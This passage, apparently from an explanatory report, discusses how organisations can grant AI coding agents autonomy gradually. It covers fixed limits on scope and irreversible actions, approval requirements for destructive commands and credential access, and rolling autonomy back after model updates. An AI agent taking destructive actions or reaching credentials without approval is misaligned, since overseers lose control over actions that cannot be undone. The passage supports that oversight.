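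This combination seems best for most organisations. Limits on scope and irreversible actions would stay fixed unless people changed them after a deliberate review, and the time between checks would grow as evidence accumulates. Taneja and Weber reach a similar conclusion from their own formula. They never let a clean record remove the need for approval in 13 of their 33 classes of action, including destructive commands and access to credentials, because the damage from such an action would be unrecoverable however many clean runs came before it.

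It must also be possible to quickly withdraw any autonomy the agent earns. Suppose the shop returns its coding agent to the two-hour limit after each model update and then repeats the 15 nights of tests. If the provider updates the model every month, the agent will spend about half its time under the lower limit. A spending limit set at the bank doesn't need retesting after each update, because it works the same way whichever model is running.
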